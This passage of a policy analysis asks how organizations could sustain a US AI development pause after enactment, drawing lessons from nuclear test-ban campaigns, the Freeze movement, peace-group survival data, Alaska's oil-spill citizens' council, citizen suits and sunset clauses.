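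The weapons program continued with little interruption. To win the military chiefs' support, Kennedy had promised an aggressive program of underground tests and continued funding for the weapons laboratories. Boyer reports that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, and Gerber (2023), in *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, also finds that underground testing increased. Boyer's comparison exaggerates the rise because the earlier period includes a voluntary moratorium from late 1958 to September 1961. The National Security Archive (2003) attributes the end of that moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides. The Soviet Union resumed first, and the United States followed two weeks later.

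The treaty held, although SANE could have done little to defend it by the late 1960s. None of its three original parties has tested aboveground since, and the laboratories had little reason to attack a ban that let them keep testing underground. SANE's decline probably mattered more for its demand to ban underground tests too, because governments did not sign a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996.

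### The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign put the proposal to town meetings, state legislatures and voters, and won almost everywhere. On June 12, 1982, between 750,000 and a million people rallied for disarmament in New York.

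Kleidman estimates that the campaign had 1,800 chapters, 36 times the number of local groups that PauseAI US reports. He estimates it had 45,000 to 72,000 volunteers, assuming 25 to 40 per chapter. At its peak, the national office had 25 paid staff and spent $1.3 million a year in 1984 dollars (about $4 million today), much of it from foundations and large donors. State and local chapters employed the equivalent of another 55 full-time staff.

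A freeze resolution failed in the House by two votes in August 1982. In May 1983 the House passed a nonbinding one, 278 to 149, with an amendment that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow. Later that month the House released money to test the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate set aside its own freeze proposal in October. In 1984 President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against a Democrat who supported it.

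After that the campaign lost staff, chapters and volunteers. In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), the political scientist David Meyer argues that the Freeze had grown because Reagan's arms buildup and loose talk about nuclear war pushed established experts and politicians into opposition, and they brought activists money, press attention and respectability. Once Congress had debated a freeze and Reagan had returned to arms talks, these allies had less use for a protest movement. Kleidman reports that Meyer and Pam Solo, a Freeze staff member, also argued that the national staff let politicians take over leadership of the campaign, which left volunteers with little to do.

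A pause campaign could face the same problem if the sponsors of its bill became its main spokesmen. Legislators can change priorities after one bad election, as they did after 1984. Thomas Rochon and Daniel Mazmanian, in *Social Movements and the Policy Process* (1993), compared the Freeze, which tried to change policy from outside, with campaigns against hazardous waste. They thought the hazardous waste campaigners gained more lasting influence by winning a right to take part in decisions. For an AI pause, the equivalent would be a guaranteed place for outside groups in the new department's rulemaking.

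Rochon and Meyer's collection *Coalitions and Political Movements* (1997) treats the Freeze as an alliance of groups that already had their own aims. Pacifists, doctors, churches and arms control specialists could all support a one-sentence demand. They agreed much less on whether to back a weaker bill, a test ban or a particular candidate, and after 1984 many of them went back to their own work.

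The Freeze merged with SANE in 1987. SANE had recovered under new leadership and had about 150,000 members, while the Freeze still had many local chapters. According to Katz's *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy*, the merged group kept a ban on all nuclear tests among its main goals. It took the name Peace Action in 1993. Some of the campaign's allies in Congress also kept working on the issue. In 1986 the House voted for a one-year halt to all but the smallest tests, but Democratic leaders dropped it before Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Iceland. In 2024, Meyer credited the antinuclear campaigns with helping to restrain testing, some weapons systems and military spending. If he is right, the Freeze had more influence than its own vote in Congress suggests, although the organization did not last long enough to use that influence.

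### Which peace groups survived

Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo studied the decline group by group in *Organizational Mortality in a Declining Social Movement* (1995). They used data from a 1988 survey by the sociologist Mary Anna Colwell, who found the groups in a national directory of peace groups. The directory had already shrunk from 8,800 groups in 1986 to 7,700 in 1987. Colwell wrote to every suitable group that reported an annual budget of at least $30,000 and to a random 5 percent of the others, and 411 groups replied.

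In 1992 a team that included Edwards and Marullo tried to reach all 411 again. Colwell and Bond (1994), in *American Peace Movement Organizations*, report that 57 had closed or stopped working on peace. The team presumed that another 33 were gone, because neither letters nor telephone calls reached them. That is 90 groups, or 22 percent, in four years. Subtracting the groups still on the team's 1992 mailing list from those that answered in 1988 shows how much size mattered:

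| | Budget of $30,000 or more | Smaller or unreported budget |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that answered in 1988 | 272 | 139 |
| Gone or presumed gone by 1992 | 39 (14%) | 51 (37%) |
| Median members, 1988 and 1992 | 1,500 and 1,000 | 63 and 45 |
| Median yearly spending, 1988 and 1992 | $85,000 and $110,700 | $6,250 and $2,800 |

Small groups made up more than 90 percent of the movement but only a third of the survey. If the sample represented them fairly, about 35 percent of all US peace groups disappeared between 1988 and 1992. The figure could be higher, since a group close to collapse in 1988 was probably less likely to fill in a long questionnaire. It could be lower if some of the 33 groups counted as gone had only moved. The 1992 medians cover only surviving groups. Even so, the larger survivors had fewer members than before, though slightly more money after inflation.

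Edwards and Marullo found that, across their whole sample, small groups, groups that lacked outside recognition and groups in what organizational researchers call adolescence were more likely to die. Adolescence comes after the first few years, when the founders' money and enthusiasm run out and the group has not yet found a steady replacement. Two-thirds of the small groups in the survey had begun between 1980 and 1987, so many reached that stage just as the Cold War ended.

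The predictors also differed by type of group. Small local groups tended to die when they lacked basic structure and resources. The survival of larger local and regional groups depended more on what they did and whether others saw them as legitimate. National groups did better if they worked on a broad range of peace issues and avoided affiliations that damaged their reputation. To the researchers' surprise, small local groups with some paid staff were more likely to die than those run only by volunteers, as Kim (2012) notes in *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009*. A small group that relies on one salary may find it hard to go back to unpaid work when the money stops.

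If PauseAI US's 50 local groups closed at the same rate as the small peace groups, it would lose about 18 of them in four years. PauseAI Global began in 2023, so many of its chapters would be only a few years old if a pause became law in 2029. The finding about national groups is a problem for the pause campaign because PauseAI's charter is partly meant to keep its focus narrow. A broader agenda might help the organization survive but leave fewer people to work on the pause.

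The Soviet Union collapsed during the period the study covers, which made nuclear war seem less likely whatever campaigners had done. The study therefore measures how groups fare when people stop feeling threatened, which can happen without a win. Marullo, Ron Pagnucco and Jackie Smith found in *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* that the surviving groups also shifted their emphasis from agreements between the two superpowers, such as a freeze, toward broader ideas about global cooperation. According to Colwell and Bond, the three researchers saw this as an attempt to keep committed activists, who wanted a fuller account of the problem than the general public did. A pause group that changed in the same way might keep its core members but find it harder to rouse voters over a spending clause.

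### The 1992 moratorium

During those four years, campaigners won the halt to underground tests that SANE had failed to get in 1963. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in October 1991, which removed the main military argument for continuing. In 1992 Sen. Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, and two Democrats, James Exon of Nebraska and George Mitchell of Maine, sponsored an amendment to an energy and water spending bill. The amendment stopped US tests for nine months, allowed up to 15 more for safety and reliability until September 1996, and then banned testing unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush disliked the amendment but signed the bill, which also contained money for a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state. The United States had carried out its last explosive test on September 23, 1992.

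SANE/Freeze and groups of doctors, scientists and arms control specialists lobbied for the amendment, with far fewer members than the Freeze had at its height. The Soviet halt, the Senate majority leader's support and a spending bill the president wanted seem to have mattered more than the size of the movement.

President Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993 and never used the permitted tests. The weapons laboratories could have been his strongest opponents, since they would be the ones to tell Congress if warheads became unreliable. Instead, the government offered them a way to do their job without nuclear tests. Under the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which Congress established in 1993, scientists examine aging warheads, run computer simulations and conduct experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. The administration promised about $4.5 billion a year and paid for new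 supercomputers and a huge laser at the Livermore laboratory in California. The laboratory directors accepted a complete ban in 1995.

The weapons laboratory directors also got a regular chance to object, because each year they assess whether the weapons are safe and reliable without explosive tests. Clinton said he would consider withdrawing from a test ban if they could no longer certify an essential weapon. The directors have not asked for a test. Their assessments gave later presidents a technical reason to keep the moratorium and deprived its opponents of the experts who could have made the strongest case for testing.

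Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate, where approval needed a two-thirds majority, rejected it 51 to 48 in October 1999. About four in five Americans supported the treaty in polls that year, but only four Republican senators voted for it. Its backers had pressed for hearings and a vote, and the Republican leadership scheduled the vote at short notice, before the backers had built support. The AI pause campaign has nearly as much support in polls, but even fewer Republicans in Congress support it.

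By then the 1992 ban had no legal force either. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which met the condition for lifting it. For more than 27 years after that, the United States refrained from testing, although no law or ratified treaty prevented it. George W. Bush opposed the treaty but kept the moratorium. In 2020 officials in Trump's first administration discussed a test, and senators on the armed services committee approved $10 million to prepare for one. Congress left the money out of the final bill.

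Several interests kept the moratorium in place. The laboratories had their alternative program, and Nevada politicians did not want explosions to resume near Las Vegas. The United States had conducted over 1,000 tests, more than any other country, so its military planners had reason to fear a new round would help China catch up. Advocates outside government were mostly a few small professional organizations that monitored budgets and briefed legislators. This suggests a halt can survive without a mass movement if the people with the power to end it have good reasons not to.

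### The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal

Those professional organizations depended heavily on foundations, above all the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, which had supported work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s. MacArthur supplied about a third to a half of the field's philanthropic money, depending on the year. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after a final round of about $30 million in grants, which ended in 2023.

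MacArthur left the nuclear field without achieving its main goal. It had concentrated on reducing the world's stocks of the uranium and plutonium that can make a bomb, and an outside evaluation found no realistic path to that goal in the politics of the time. A large donor to a pause campaign might also stop paying for it after judging the fight over rules hopeless, as readily as if it thought the problem solved. PauseAI Global is more exposed to this than the nuclear groups were, since most of its income had come from a single donor.

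Grantees had about two years to adjust to the withdrawal, far longer than the few months of funding that PauseAI Global had in June 2026. Even so, other foundations did not quickly replace the money, and some groups had to cut staff. When the moratorium came under direct threat two years after the last grants, the field had fewer resources than during most of the moratorium.

### Trump's order of October 2025

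On October 30, 2025, shortly before he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump announced on social media that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions or flights of missiles that can carry warheads. The Energy Department, not the Pentagon, runs the Nevada test site. Three days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

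Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, asked his officials for proposals on preparing for Russian nuclear tests. Rep. Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat, introduced a bill to block funding for explosive nuclear testing. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020. The head of the organization that monitors the test ban treaty replied that its stations had detected nothing consistent with such a test. By then, more than three months after the order, the United States had not set off a nuclear explosion.

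The order showed that the moratorium has little legal protection, since a president can seek to end it without asking Congress. But a president cannot end it quickly. The agency that runs the test site has estimated that a fully instrumented explosive test would take two to three years to prepare, which gives opponents time to go to court, seek a spending ban or wait for an election. By contrast, an AI company that still had its staff and chips could start a training run within days of a pause being lifted.

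### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments ordered, owned and paid for nuclear weapons, so Congress could stop the tests and pay the laboratories for other work from the same public budget. AI companies spend their own and their investors' money. The laboratories received $4.5 billion a year, which would come to $45 billion over ten years, while Anthropic alone has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. Congress could pay some AI researchers to do safety work during a pause, but it could not plausibly compensate the industry.

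Outsiders can also detect a nuclear test, because the explosion shakes the ground and may release radioactive gas. In 2006 the treaty's monitoring network, then only partly built, picked up North Korea's first test, with a yield of less than a kiloton. The dispute over China concerns explosions small enough to hide. An AI training run gives no comparable signal, since from outside, a data center training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

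A test ban is also a simpler rule than an AI pause. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the United States spent years accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit before the Senate approved the treaty in 1990. In 1995 Clinton chose a limit of zero, which needs no adjusting. An AI pause cannot set its limit at zero without banning ordinary software, so officials would have to defend a higher limit that developers make less meaningful each year.

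Public attention may fade less after an AI pause than it did after the 1963 test ban treaty. The treaty ended the fallout that had frightened parents, but a pause would leave people's complaints about chatbots and data centers unresolved.

The most important difference is that no large industry lost revenue when testing stopped. Boyer describes the weapons contractors' economic interests as vast, but both the 1963 treaty and the 1992 law let them keep building missiles and warheads. The Freeze would have stopped production, and Congress never enacted it. An AI pause resembles the Freeze because it would stop the work from which companies expect their future profits. The testing moratorium's long life is therefore weak evidence that a pause would last once the groups that won it had shrunk.

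## Which kinds of organization would keep up the pressure

The US halt to nuclear testing has lasted for decades largely because the weapons laboratories accepted it. AI companies, by contrast, would want a pause to end, so the pause's defenders would need organizations that still had money and people after the public lost interest. Six forms of organization could help sustain the pressure. Five already exist in or near the pause campaign, and the sixth is a watchdog that Congress writes into the law. Alaska has had such a watchdog, funded by an oil company, since 1990.

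### Six forms and how they fail

| Form | What pays for it when attention falls | Who acts | What it could do after enactment | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowed institute | Investments | Staff, contractors and grantees | File technical comments, sue, keep other groups open | Its directors choose another cause, and it has no voters behind it |
| Donor-funded staff lobby | The next grant | Professional lobbyists | Spot hostile clauses, brief legislators, draft amendments | The money runs out and the staff leave |
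| Dues-paying federation | Dues and unpaid time | Members in many districts | Call and visit legislators, testify, watch local offices | Members drift away, or tire of technical questions |
| Union or other body with a separate purpose | Dues that members pay for something else | Its lobbyists and members | Press legislators on spending bills and appointments | It accepts a separate concession |
| Election committee | Donors who fear an opponent | Consultants and advertisers | Reward or punish legislators, influence who confirms a secretary | It goes quiet between elections, or its donors want the pause to end |
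| Watchdog written into the law | A fee on the industry | Appointed citizens and a small staff | Inspect, review draft rules, publish findings | It grows too close to the industry, or Congress abolishes it |

A staff lobbyist who reads draft bills would spot a one-line spending clause the day it appeared. A federation might hear about it a week later, but could then send constituents to a legislator's district office. An endowed institute could pay for both, but the test that many US charities elect caps lobbying spending at $1 million a year, however large the budget. That would be about 2 percent of what the Future of Life Institute spent in 2025. The limit does not apply to lawsuits or comments on draft rules.

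PauseAI's leaders already expect a division of labor. In their June appeal, da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme from the strategist Bill Moyer, who held that movements stall when one of four roles is missing: citizens who treat the concern as normal, organizers, reformers inside institutions, and rebels. They see PauseAI as the organizer and leave drafting policy to groups such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. Nobody in this scheme has a right to enter a company's buildings, or an income that the company cannot cut off.

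### Where today's groups fit

The table compares the main groups by organizational form and four measures of strength: donors, members, support in both parties, and partners. "Unknown" means no published figure was found.

| Group | Closest form | Donors and runway | Members | Reach across parties | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Endowed institute | One main donor, whose gift is complete; probably years of spending, exact balance unknown | No dues payers; over 70,000 newsletter readers | Signers from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice | Convened 42 organizations |
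| ControlAI | Staff lobby | Perhaps a few million dollars a year; donors and runway unknown | No known dues payers | Over 100 British parliamentarians; US figure unknown | Works with PauseAI Germany |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Staff lobby | Probably one main funder; runway unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Staff lobby | Sought donors in 2025; runway unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Sponsored a California bill that SAG-AFTRA supported |
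| Encode | Staff lobby with student roots | Grants from two of PauseAI's funders; runway unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Sponsored the same California bill |
| PauseAI Global | Federation that lives mostly on grants | 2.6 effective donors; four months in June 2026 | Over 100 dues payers in France; elsewhere unknown | Nonpartisan by policy; results unknown | Signed the declaration |
| PauseAI US | Part federation, part staff lobby | $200,000 from the Future of Life Institute; runway unknown | Over 50 local groups founded; number still active unknown | 194 meetings with lawmakers; split by party unknown | In a quarrel that involves Americans for Responsible Innovation |
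| Public First Action | Election committee | Over $100 million raised, up to 40 percent from Anthropic; balance unknown | None | Separate super PACs for each party | Unknown |
| American Federation of Teachers | Union | Dues | 1.8 million | Mostly Democratic allies | Signed the declaration |

The table has no row for a legal watchdog because no pause group is one, and no group yet gets most of its money from dues. The largest gaps are in the information on staff lobbies, the groups most vulnerable to a donor leaving. They could easily fill two of these gaps by publishing how many months of spending their reserves would cover and how many of their meetings were with each party's offices. PauseAI US already counts its meetings, so it would only have to sort them by party.

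### How some groups kept their members active

Han, McKenna and Oyakawa (2021), in *Prisms of the People*, studied six membership groups that had gained unlikely political influence, in Arizona, Kentucky, Minnesota, Nevada, Ohio and Virginia. Many of their members were people of color or had low incomes. Futch (2023), in *Book Review*, lists four traits that the groups' members shared: they had close ties with one another, helped to decide strategy, stayed committed while accepting changes of plan, and identified with people unlike themselves.

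New Virginia Majority, then about ten years old, had campaigned to restore voting rights to people with felony convictions. Governor Terry McAuliffe's administration had restored those rights to 172,000 people by 2018. To find out whether the group had gained influence beyond that one policy, Han and colleagues asked all 49 Democrats in Virginia's House of Delegates which of 39 organizations they planned strategy with, without revealing which one interested them. Twenty replied. New Virginia Majority ranked fifth for influence in the resulting network, behind four state affiliates of national bodies such as the Sierra Club and Planned Parenthood. It also did more than any other organization to connect people who had no direct link. Twenty replies from one party are thin evidence, and the delegates who knew such groups best may have been the most likely to answer.

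Later events in Virginia show how far such influence can protect a policy. Glenn Youngkin, a Republican who became governor in 2022, ended his predecessors' largely automatic restoration and went back to deciding case by case. Influence among Democratic delegates could not prevent this, because the governor alone made these decisions. But Democrats in the legislature remained committed to the issue, and in 2025 they gave first approval to a constitutional amendment that would make restoration automatic. A pause would face a similar risk wherever the law left a decision to one official.

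In an interview with Farrell (2021), a political scientist, the three researchers said that "policy without power is fragile". As an example of how groups hold together during a long campaign, they described a coalition in Cincinnati that had worked for more than ten years toward publicly funded preschool and nearly split over how to pay for it. The group that represented the poorest families gave up its demand for a wealth tax and accepted a property tax. In return, business leaders agreed to direct resources to poor families. Members of a pause group might have to make a similar bargain over a threshold, and would need to trust the leaders who proposed it.

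Several of the groups' leaders worried about money from foundations. Doran Schrantz of ISAIAH, a Minnesota group, warned that it can "defang" an organizer, according to *Constituency as an Independent Source of Power*, the Social Science Research Council's excerpt from the book. A leader who needs the next grant can no longer challenge the funder. The same excerpt describes long petition lists as props, since officials can wait for the signers to lose interest. This is a problem for a campaign whose largest membership figure is 100,000 signatures.

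The book's main weakness as evidence is that the researchers chose the groups because they had succeeded. Other groups may have had the same four traits and failed. Futch also notes that the findings do not fully generalize. Members of these groups wanted the vote, legal status or schooling for people they knew, but a pause would give its supporters no such visible benefit.

### The Prince William Sound council

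In 1987 a few people from Cordova, an Alaskan fishing town, asked the Alyeska Pipeline Service Company to set up a citizens' group to advise it on pollution. Alyeska, which runs the trans-Alaska pipeline and its tanker terminal at Valdez for a group of oil companies, refused. On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Alyeska's owners then replaced its management, and the new president invited local people to review its spill response plan.

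The citizens used the invitation to set up a permanent council. *Proposal to establish a nationwide network of Regional Citizen Advisory Councils* (Steiner 1994) attaches a 1993 article in which three people from the council describe the negotiations. The citizens insisted on independence, access to Alyeska's facilities, guaranteed annual funding, and a contract that would last as long as oil flowed through the pipeline. Alyeska accepted all four conditions in February 1990, after six months of talks.

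Congress put a similar arrangement into the Oil Pollution Act that August, and many of the council's founders had lobbied for it. Alaska's three members of Congress, all Republicans, led a bipartisan effort, according to *Role of Citizen Oversight in the Safe Management of Oil Transportation Operations* (2012), by the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC).

The act, in the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, records a widespread belief that complacency among industry and government staff contributed to the spill, and prescribes citizen involvement as one remedy. By default, seven local governments each choose one of a council's voting members, and the governor appoints six more from names that local interests put forward. An existing group can serve as the council instead if Alyeska funds it by contract and the president certifies each year that it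 serves the act's purposes and represents the area. The Prince William Sound council has qualified this way since 1991, and the Coast Guard now carries out the annual review, as PWSRCAC explains.

#### Budget

The council received $4.28 million from Alyeska in the year to June 2025, or 97 percent of its revenue, according to PWSRCAC's *Financial Statements* (2025). That is more than PauseAI's most ambitious annual budget. Alyeska's annual payment began at $2 million and rises with inflation.

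The council has lasted for more than 36 years because its main donor, Alyeska, cannot easily leave. It looks fragile on the measures used for pause groups. It has about 1.1 effective donors, the same as the estimate for the Future of Life Institute, and its net assets would cover about four and a half months of spending. But if Alyeska broke the contract, the act's default rules would apply. Under those rules, approval of the operators' spill plans is effective only while a council has its funding, and the operators need approved plans to ship oil. Alyeska still has some leverage, since the two sides periodically review the amount of funding and the company may audit the council's work.

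#### Powers and record

The council can visit the terminal, commission its own research, review spill plans and watch emergency drills, but its role is only advisory. The act forbids councils created under it to sue anyone except over a contract, though the ban may not cover a council that already existed. The default rules do not bind anyone while the Alyeska contract satisfies the act. They would require federal agencies to consult a council before acting on permits, and would entitle it to written reasons within five days when a body of industry and government representatives rejected its advice. Some agencies consult the council even though these rules do not bind them.

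The council's clearest early success came after it drew attention to oil that escapes the first cleanup. Alaska then required tanker owners to have plans by June 1992 for protecting nearby shores. That year the council also sat on a 26-member committee that helped the Coast Guard write a rule on spill plans for ships. Volunteers spent eight months on it, which few protest groups could match.

The council then pressed Alyeska to capture the vapors, including the carcinogen benzene, that escaped as tankers loaded. Alyeska finished installing the equipment at its two active berths in 1998, PWSRCAC reports. A 1995 federal rule had also required controls at the terminal, so the council deserves only part of the credit. The council's scientists have tested mussels and sediment for oil pollution since 1993, and it budgeted $150,460 for the work in fiscal year 2025, according to PWSRCAC's *Long Range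 Planning*. The council has also published a report on risks and safety culture at Alyeska's terminal, although Alyeska funds the council, PWSRCAC notes.

No spill on the scale of the Exxon Valdez has happened in the sound since 1989. Double hulls and tug escorts have done much to prevent one, so it is hard to say how much the council added. In addition, most of the evidence that the council is effective comes from the council or its supporters.

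#### Conflicts

Alyeska officials objected at first that the council aired disagreements in public before the two sides could settle them. The council replied that secrecy would make it look like the company's lapdog. Eleven of its 18 member organizations were local governments, which have to meet in public. Company officials questioned whether directors spoke for local citizens or for themselves, and the directors answered that their member organizations could replace them.

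Congress had modeled the scheme on the Sullom Voe oil terminal in Scotland. The local authority there, the Shetland Islands Council, controlled the harbor and owned half of the association that ran the terminal, whereas the Alaskan council can only persuade.

Its volunteers also burned out, and its first leaders began to leave within about three years. The 1993 article gives public forgetfulness as a reason for the council to exist, since the council "pays attention on behalf of the communities and interests it represents". Steiner called the Alaskan program an unequivocal success and proposed councils for other oil ports. Congress created the two Alaskan programs in 1990, within 18 months of a disaster, and wrote that similar programs should eventually follow elsewhere, but the act still provides for only those two.

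### What an AI watchdog would need

The finances would be the easiest part to copy. If five large AI developers split a budget the size of the Alaskan council's, each would pay about $860,000 a year. Congress could require companies to pay in order to keep selling their existing models. Companies might argue in court that the law forced them to subsidize their critics, an objection that Alyeska largely gave up by signing a contract.

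A contract could be signed before a pause. Anthropic has committed to hosting outside evaluators. If it also guaranteed them money, access and independence for as long as it trained frontier models, the contract would resemble Alyeska's. Companies are most likely to accept such terms just after an incident, when they need to repair their reputations.

Choosing the watchdog's members would be harder. Fishing towns and Alaska Native villages have an obvious claim to seats on the Alaskan council because they are beside the tanker route, but no region has a comparable claim over AI. Congress could give seats to bodies like those that signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, among them SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and Common Cause, a group that campaigns for accountable government. They would bring members and support from left and right, but might spend their time on digital replicas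 of performers or on chatbots. The watchdog would also need engineers, many of whom would have worked for the companies. And it could not be as open as the Alaskan council, because details of frontier models are trade secrets and could help people misuse the models.

### Citizen suits

Several US environmental laws let outsiders sue when the government will not, though they give them no funding. The Clean Air Act of 1970 was the first major one, and the Clean Water Act followed in 1972. Under the Clean Water Act, a citizen must give 60 days' notice to the company, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency before suing a polluter. The citizen cannot sue if the government is already diligently prosecuting the violation. Otherwise, a judge can order the company to comply and to pay penalties, which go to the Treasury. The judge can also make the losing side pay the winner's legal costs.

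Citizens can also sue the agency if it fails to do something the law requires, such as issuing a rule by a deadline. If a pause law required the secretary to review the computing threshold by a fixed date each year, advocates could sue if the review didn't happen. A judge could order the secretary to make a decision but normally could not choose the threshold.

Suing an AI company would be harder because of standing, the rule that a plaintiff must have suffered or be about to suffer a concrete injury. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot waive this requirement by letting anyone sue. Someone who stops swimming in a river because it is polluted has such an injury, but a person who fears extinction shares that risk with everyone else, and a court would probably call it speculative. A rival company that had obeyed the pause and lost customers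 to a violator would have a much stronger claim, so AI companies might be the best private enforcers of a pause.

Congress could instead let citizens sue on the government's behalf for a share of the penalty, as the False Claims Act does for fraud. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that citizens have standing to bring such suits, but in 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the suits infringe on the president's constitutional powers.

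Plaintiffs also need evidence. Clean Water Act suits often rely on pollution reports that companies must file and the public can read. A pause law would need an equivalent, such as a public register of large training runs, which volunteers could check.

Congress can undo a court victory. In 2010 environmental groups persuaded a federal judge to restore protection for gray wolves in Montana and Idaho. In April 2011 Congress used a clause in a budget bill to remove the protection again and bar courts from reviewing the decision. A group that could only sue would have had no way to respond.

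### Renewal dates

A law that expires on a fixed date gives its supporters a reason to organize again. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their election rules. That requirement was temporary, and Congress renewed it in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006. Civil rights groups prepared for each deadline and sometimes won more than a renewal, as in 1975, when Congress extended the act to protect voters who spoke languages other than English.

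The renewals also gave opponents something to challenge in court. Shelby County, Alabama, sued over the 2006 renewal, and in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which places the requirement covered, objecting that Congress still relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s. Congress has not agreed on a new formula, so the requirement has had almost no effect since.

Supporters may therefore try to extend or remove the deadline. The 1990 oil law also created a research body in Alaska, the Oil Spill Recovery Institute, and scheduled it to end in 2000. Amendments listed in the U.S. Code show that Congress moved the end of its funding to 2006 and then to 2012. In 2005 Congress replaced the date with a condition, so the funding now ends a year after oil and gas production in Alaska stops. The institute paid for research and had few enemies, so its three successes are weak evidence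 that supporters could do the same for a law that a rich industry wants to end.

A fixed end date would also require supporters to win votes to keep the pause. To repeal a permanent pause, opponents would need the House, in practice 60 senators, and the president. To stop a renewal, they would need only a House majority, 41 senators, or a president whose veto Congress could not override. If each renewal had an 80 percent chance of passing, the pause would have about a 51 percent chance (0.8³) of surviving three. Opponents would know years ahead when to advertise, and companies could buy chips and prepare training runs for the day after the deadline.

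Congress could avoid much of this by putting the expiration date on something that companies want. The pause could have no end date, while the department's power to grant charters for new systems lapsed every four years. Companies would then need Congress to act as much as advocates did, so both would come to the negotiation. The companies would still press for weaker rules in exchange for their support.

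### A hypothetical scenario: two quiet years and a spending clause

Suppose Congress enacts a pause in March 2029. Companies obey it, nothing alarming happens, and by early 2031 AI gets little news coverage. In January 2031 the pause groups' largest donor moves to another cause. In June a House subcommittee adds one sentence to a spending bill for the fiscal year that begins on October 1. The sentence forbids the department to spend money enforcing the pause against systems trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

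**The staff lobby** would understand the sentence at once but might close before it could fight it. If it spent $1 million a year, got 60 percent of its income from the departing donor and held four months of spending in reserve, it would lose $600,000 a year and close in late July. Congress often settles spending bills months later than that. If the lobby cut its spending by half in January, its reserve would last more than three years, but its directors would have to dismiss about half the staff when nothing seemed urgent.

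**An endowed institute** could keep the lobby going for $600,000 a year, about 1.3 percent of what the Future of Life Institute spent in 2025. Most of that money would count toward the institute's $1 million lobbying limit. If the institute were the donor that left, as could easily happen with PauseAI, its wealth would be of no use to the campaign.

**The federation** would have about 745 members two years after enactment if it shrank from 2,500 as in the membership model. If they all lived in the United States and were spread evenly, about 100 would live in the districts of the 60 or so representatives on the House Appropriations Committee. Dues of $10 a month would bring in about $89,000 a year, enough for one organizer. A hundred people who knew each other and had met their representative's staff could still make the clause embarrassing. Han and her colleagues told Farrell that this kind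 of commitment "cannot be constructed overnight", so recruits who joined in June would help much less.

**The union** would still have its lobbyists and income, but its leaders would have their own requests in that year's spending bills, and the clause would not directly affect their members. They would probably sign a letter, and might do more if the pause law had made workplace rules a condition of ending the pause, because the clause would then weaken their bargaining position.

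**The election committee** could threaten the clause's sponsor with advertising in the 2032 primary, which would begin within a year. The threat would be credible only if the committee still had money, and fundraising is hard in an odd-numbered year when nobody is alarmed. Donors who held AI shares would gain if the clause passed.

**The legal watchdog** would still receive its fee, because the money would come from companies, not the spending bill. Its staff would already be tracking the threshold and could publish a list of the training runs the clause would allow. It could do little lobbying. ProPublica's *Lobbying Relationship* lists about $10,000 in spending by the Alaskan council in one lobbying relationship, which covered fiscal 2025 spending bills and money for weather buoys.

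Citizen suits would not help, because judges would have to apply the clause once it became law.

Delay would favor the defenders. If Congress missed the October deadline, it would probably pass a temporary bill that continued the previous year's terms, without the new clause. Forty-one senators could also block a final bill that contained it, though few would risk a government shutdown over a computing threshold. The defenders' best chance would be to have the clause removed quietly in committee, which would take someone to explain it, a few constituents to complain and a legislator willing to act. A watchdog and a small federation could supply the explanation and the complaints even after the donor left, but they would have to know each other before June.

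### The case that no movement is needed

A pause might survive without any of this. In a 2021 webinar, Han and colleagues themselves cited the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and his coauthors, who followed 98 policy disputes in Washington. The side with more high-level allies in government won 78 percent of the time, and the side with more former officials among its lobbyists won 63 percent. Baumgartner's team also found that nothing changed for years on most issues, which would favor a pause once it was in force. On this view, advocates should cultivate a few senators and senior officials, who are easier to reach than thousands of members. But allies lose elections, and companies can hire former officials more easily than advocates can.

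A new department might defend itself. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. But David Lewis later found that 62 percent of the agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997, and that agencies were at greater risk when their political opponents held power. Even a department that survived might not protect the pause. Under the Sanders bill, its main permanent job would be to charter new systems, so its staff could reasonably see the end of the pause as the start of their real work.

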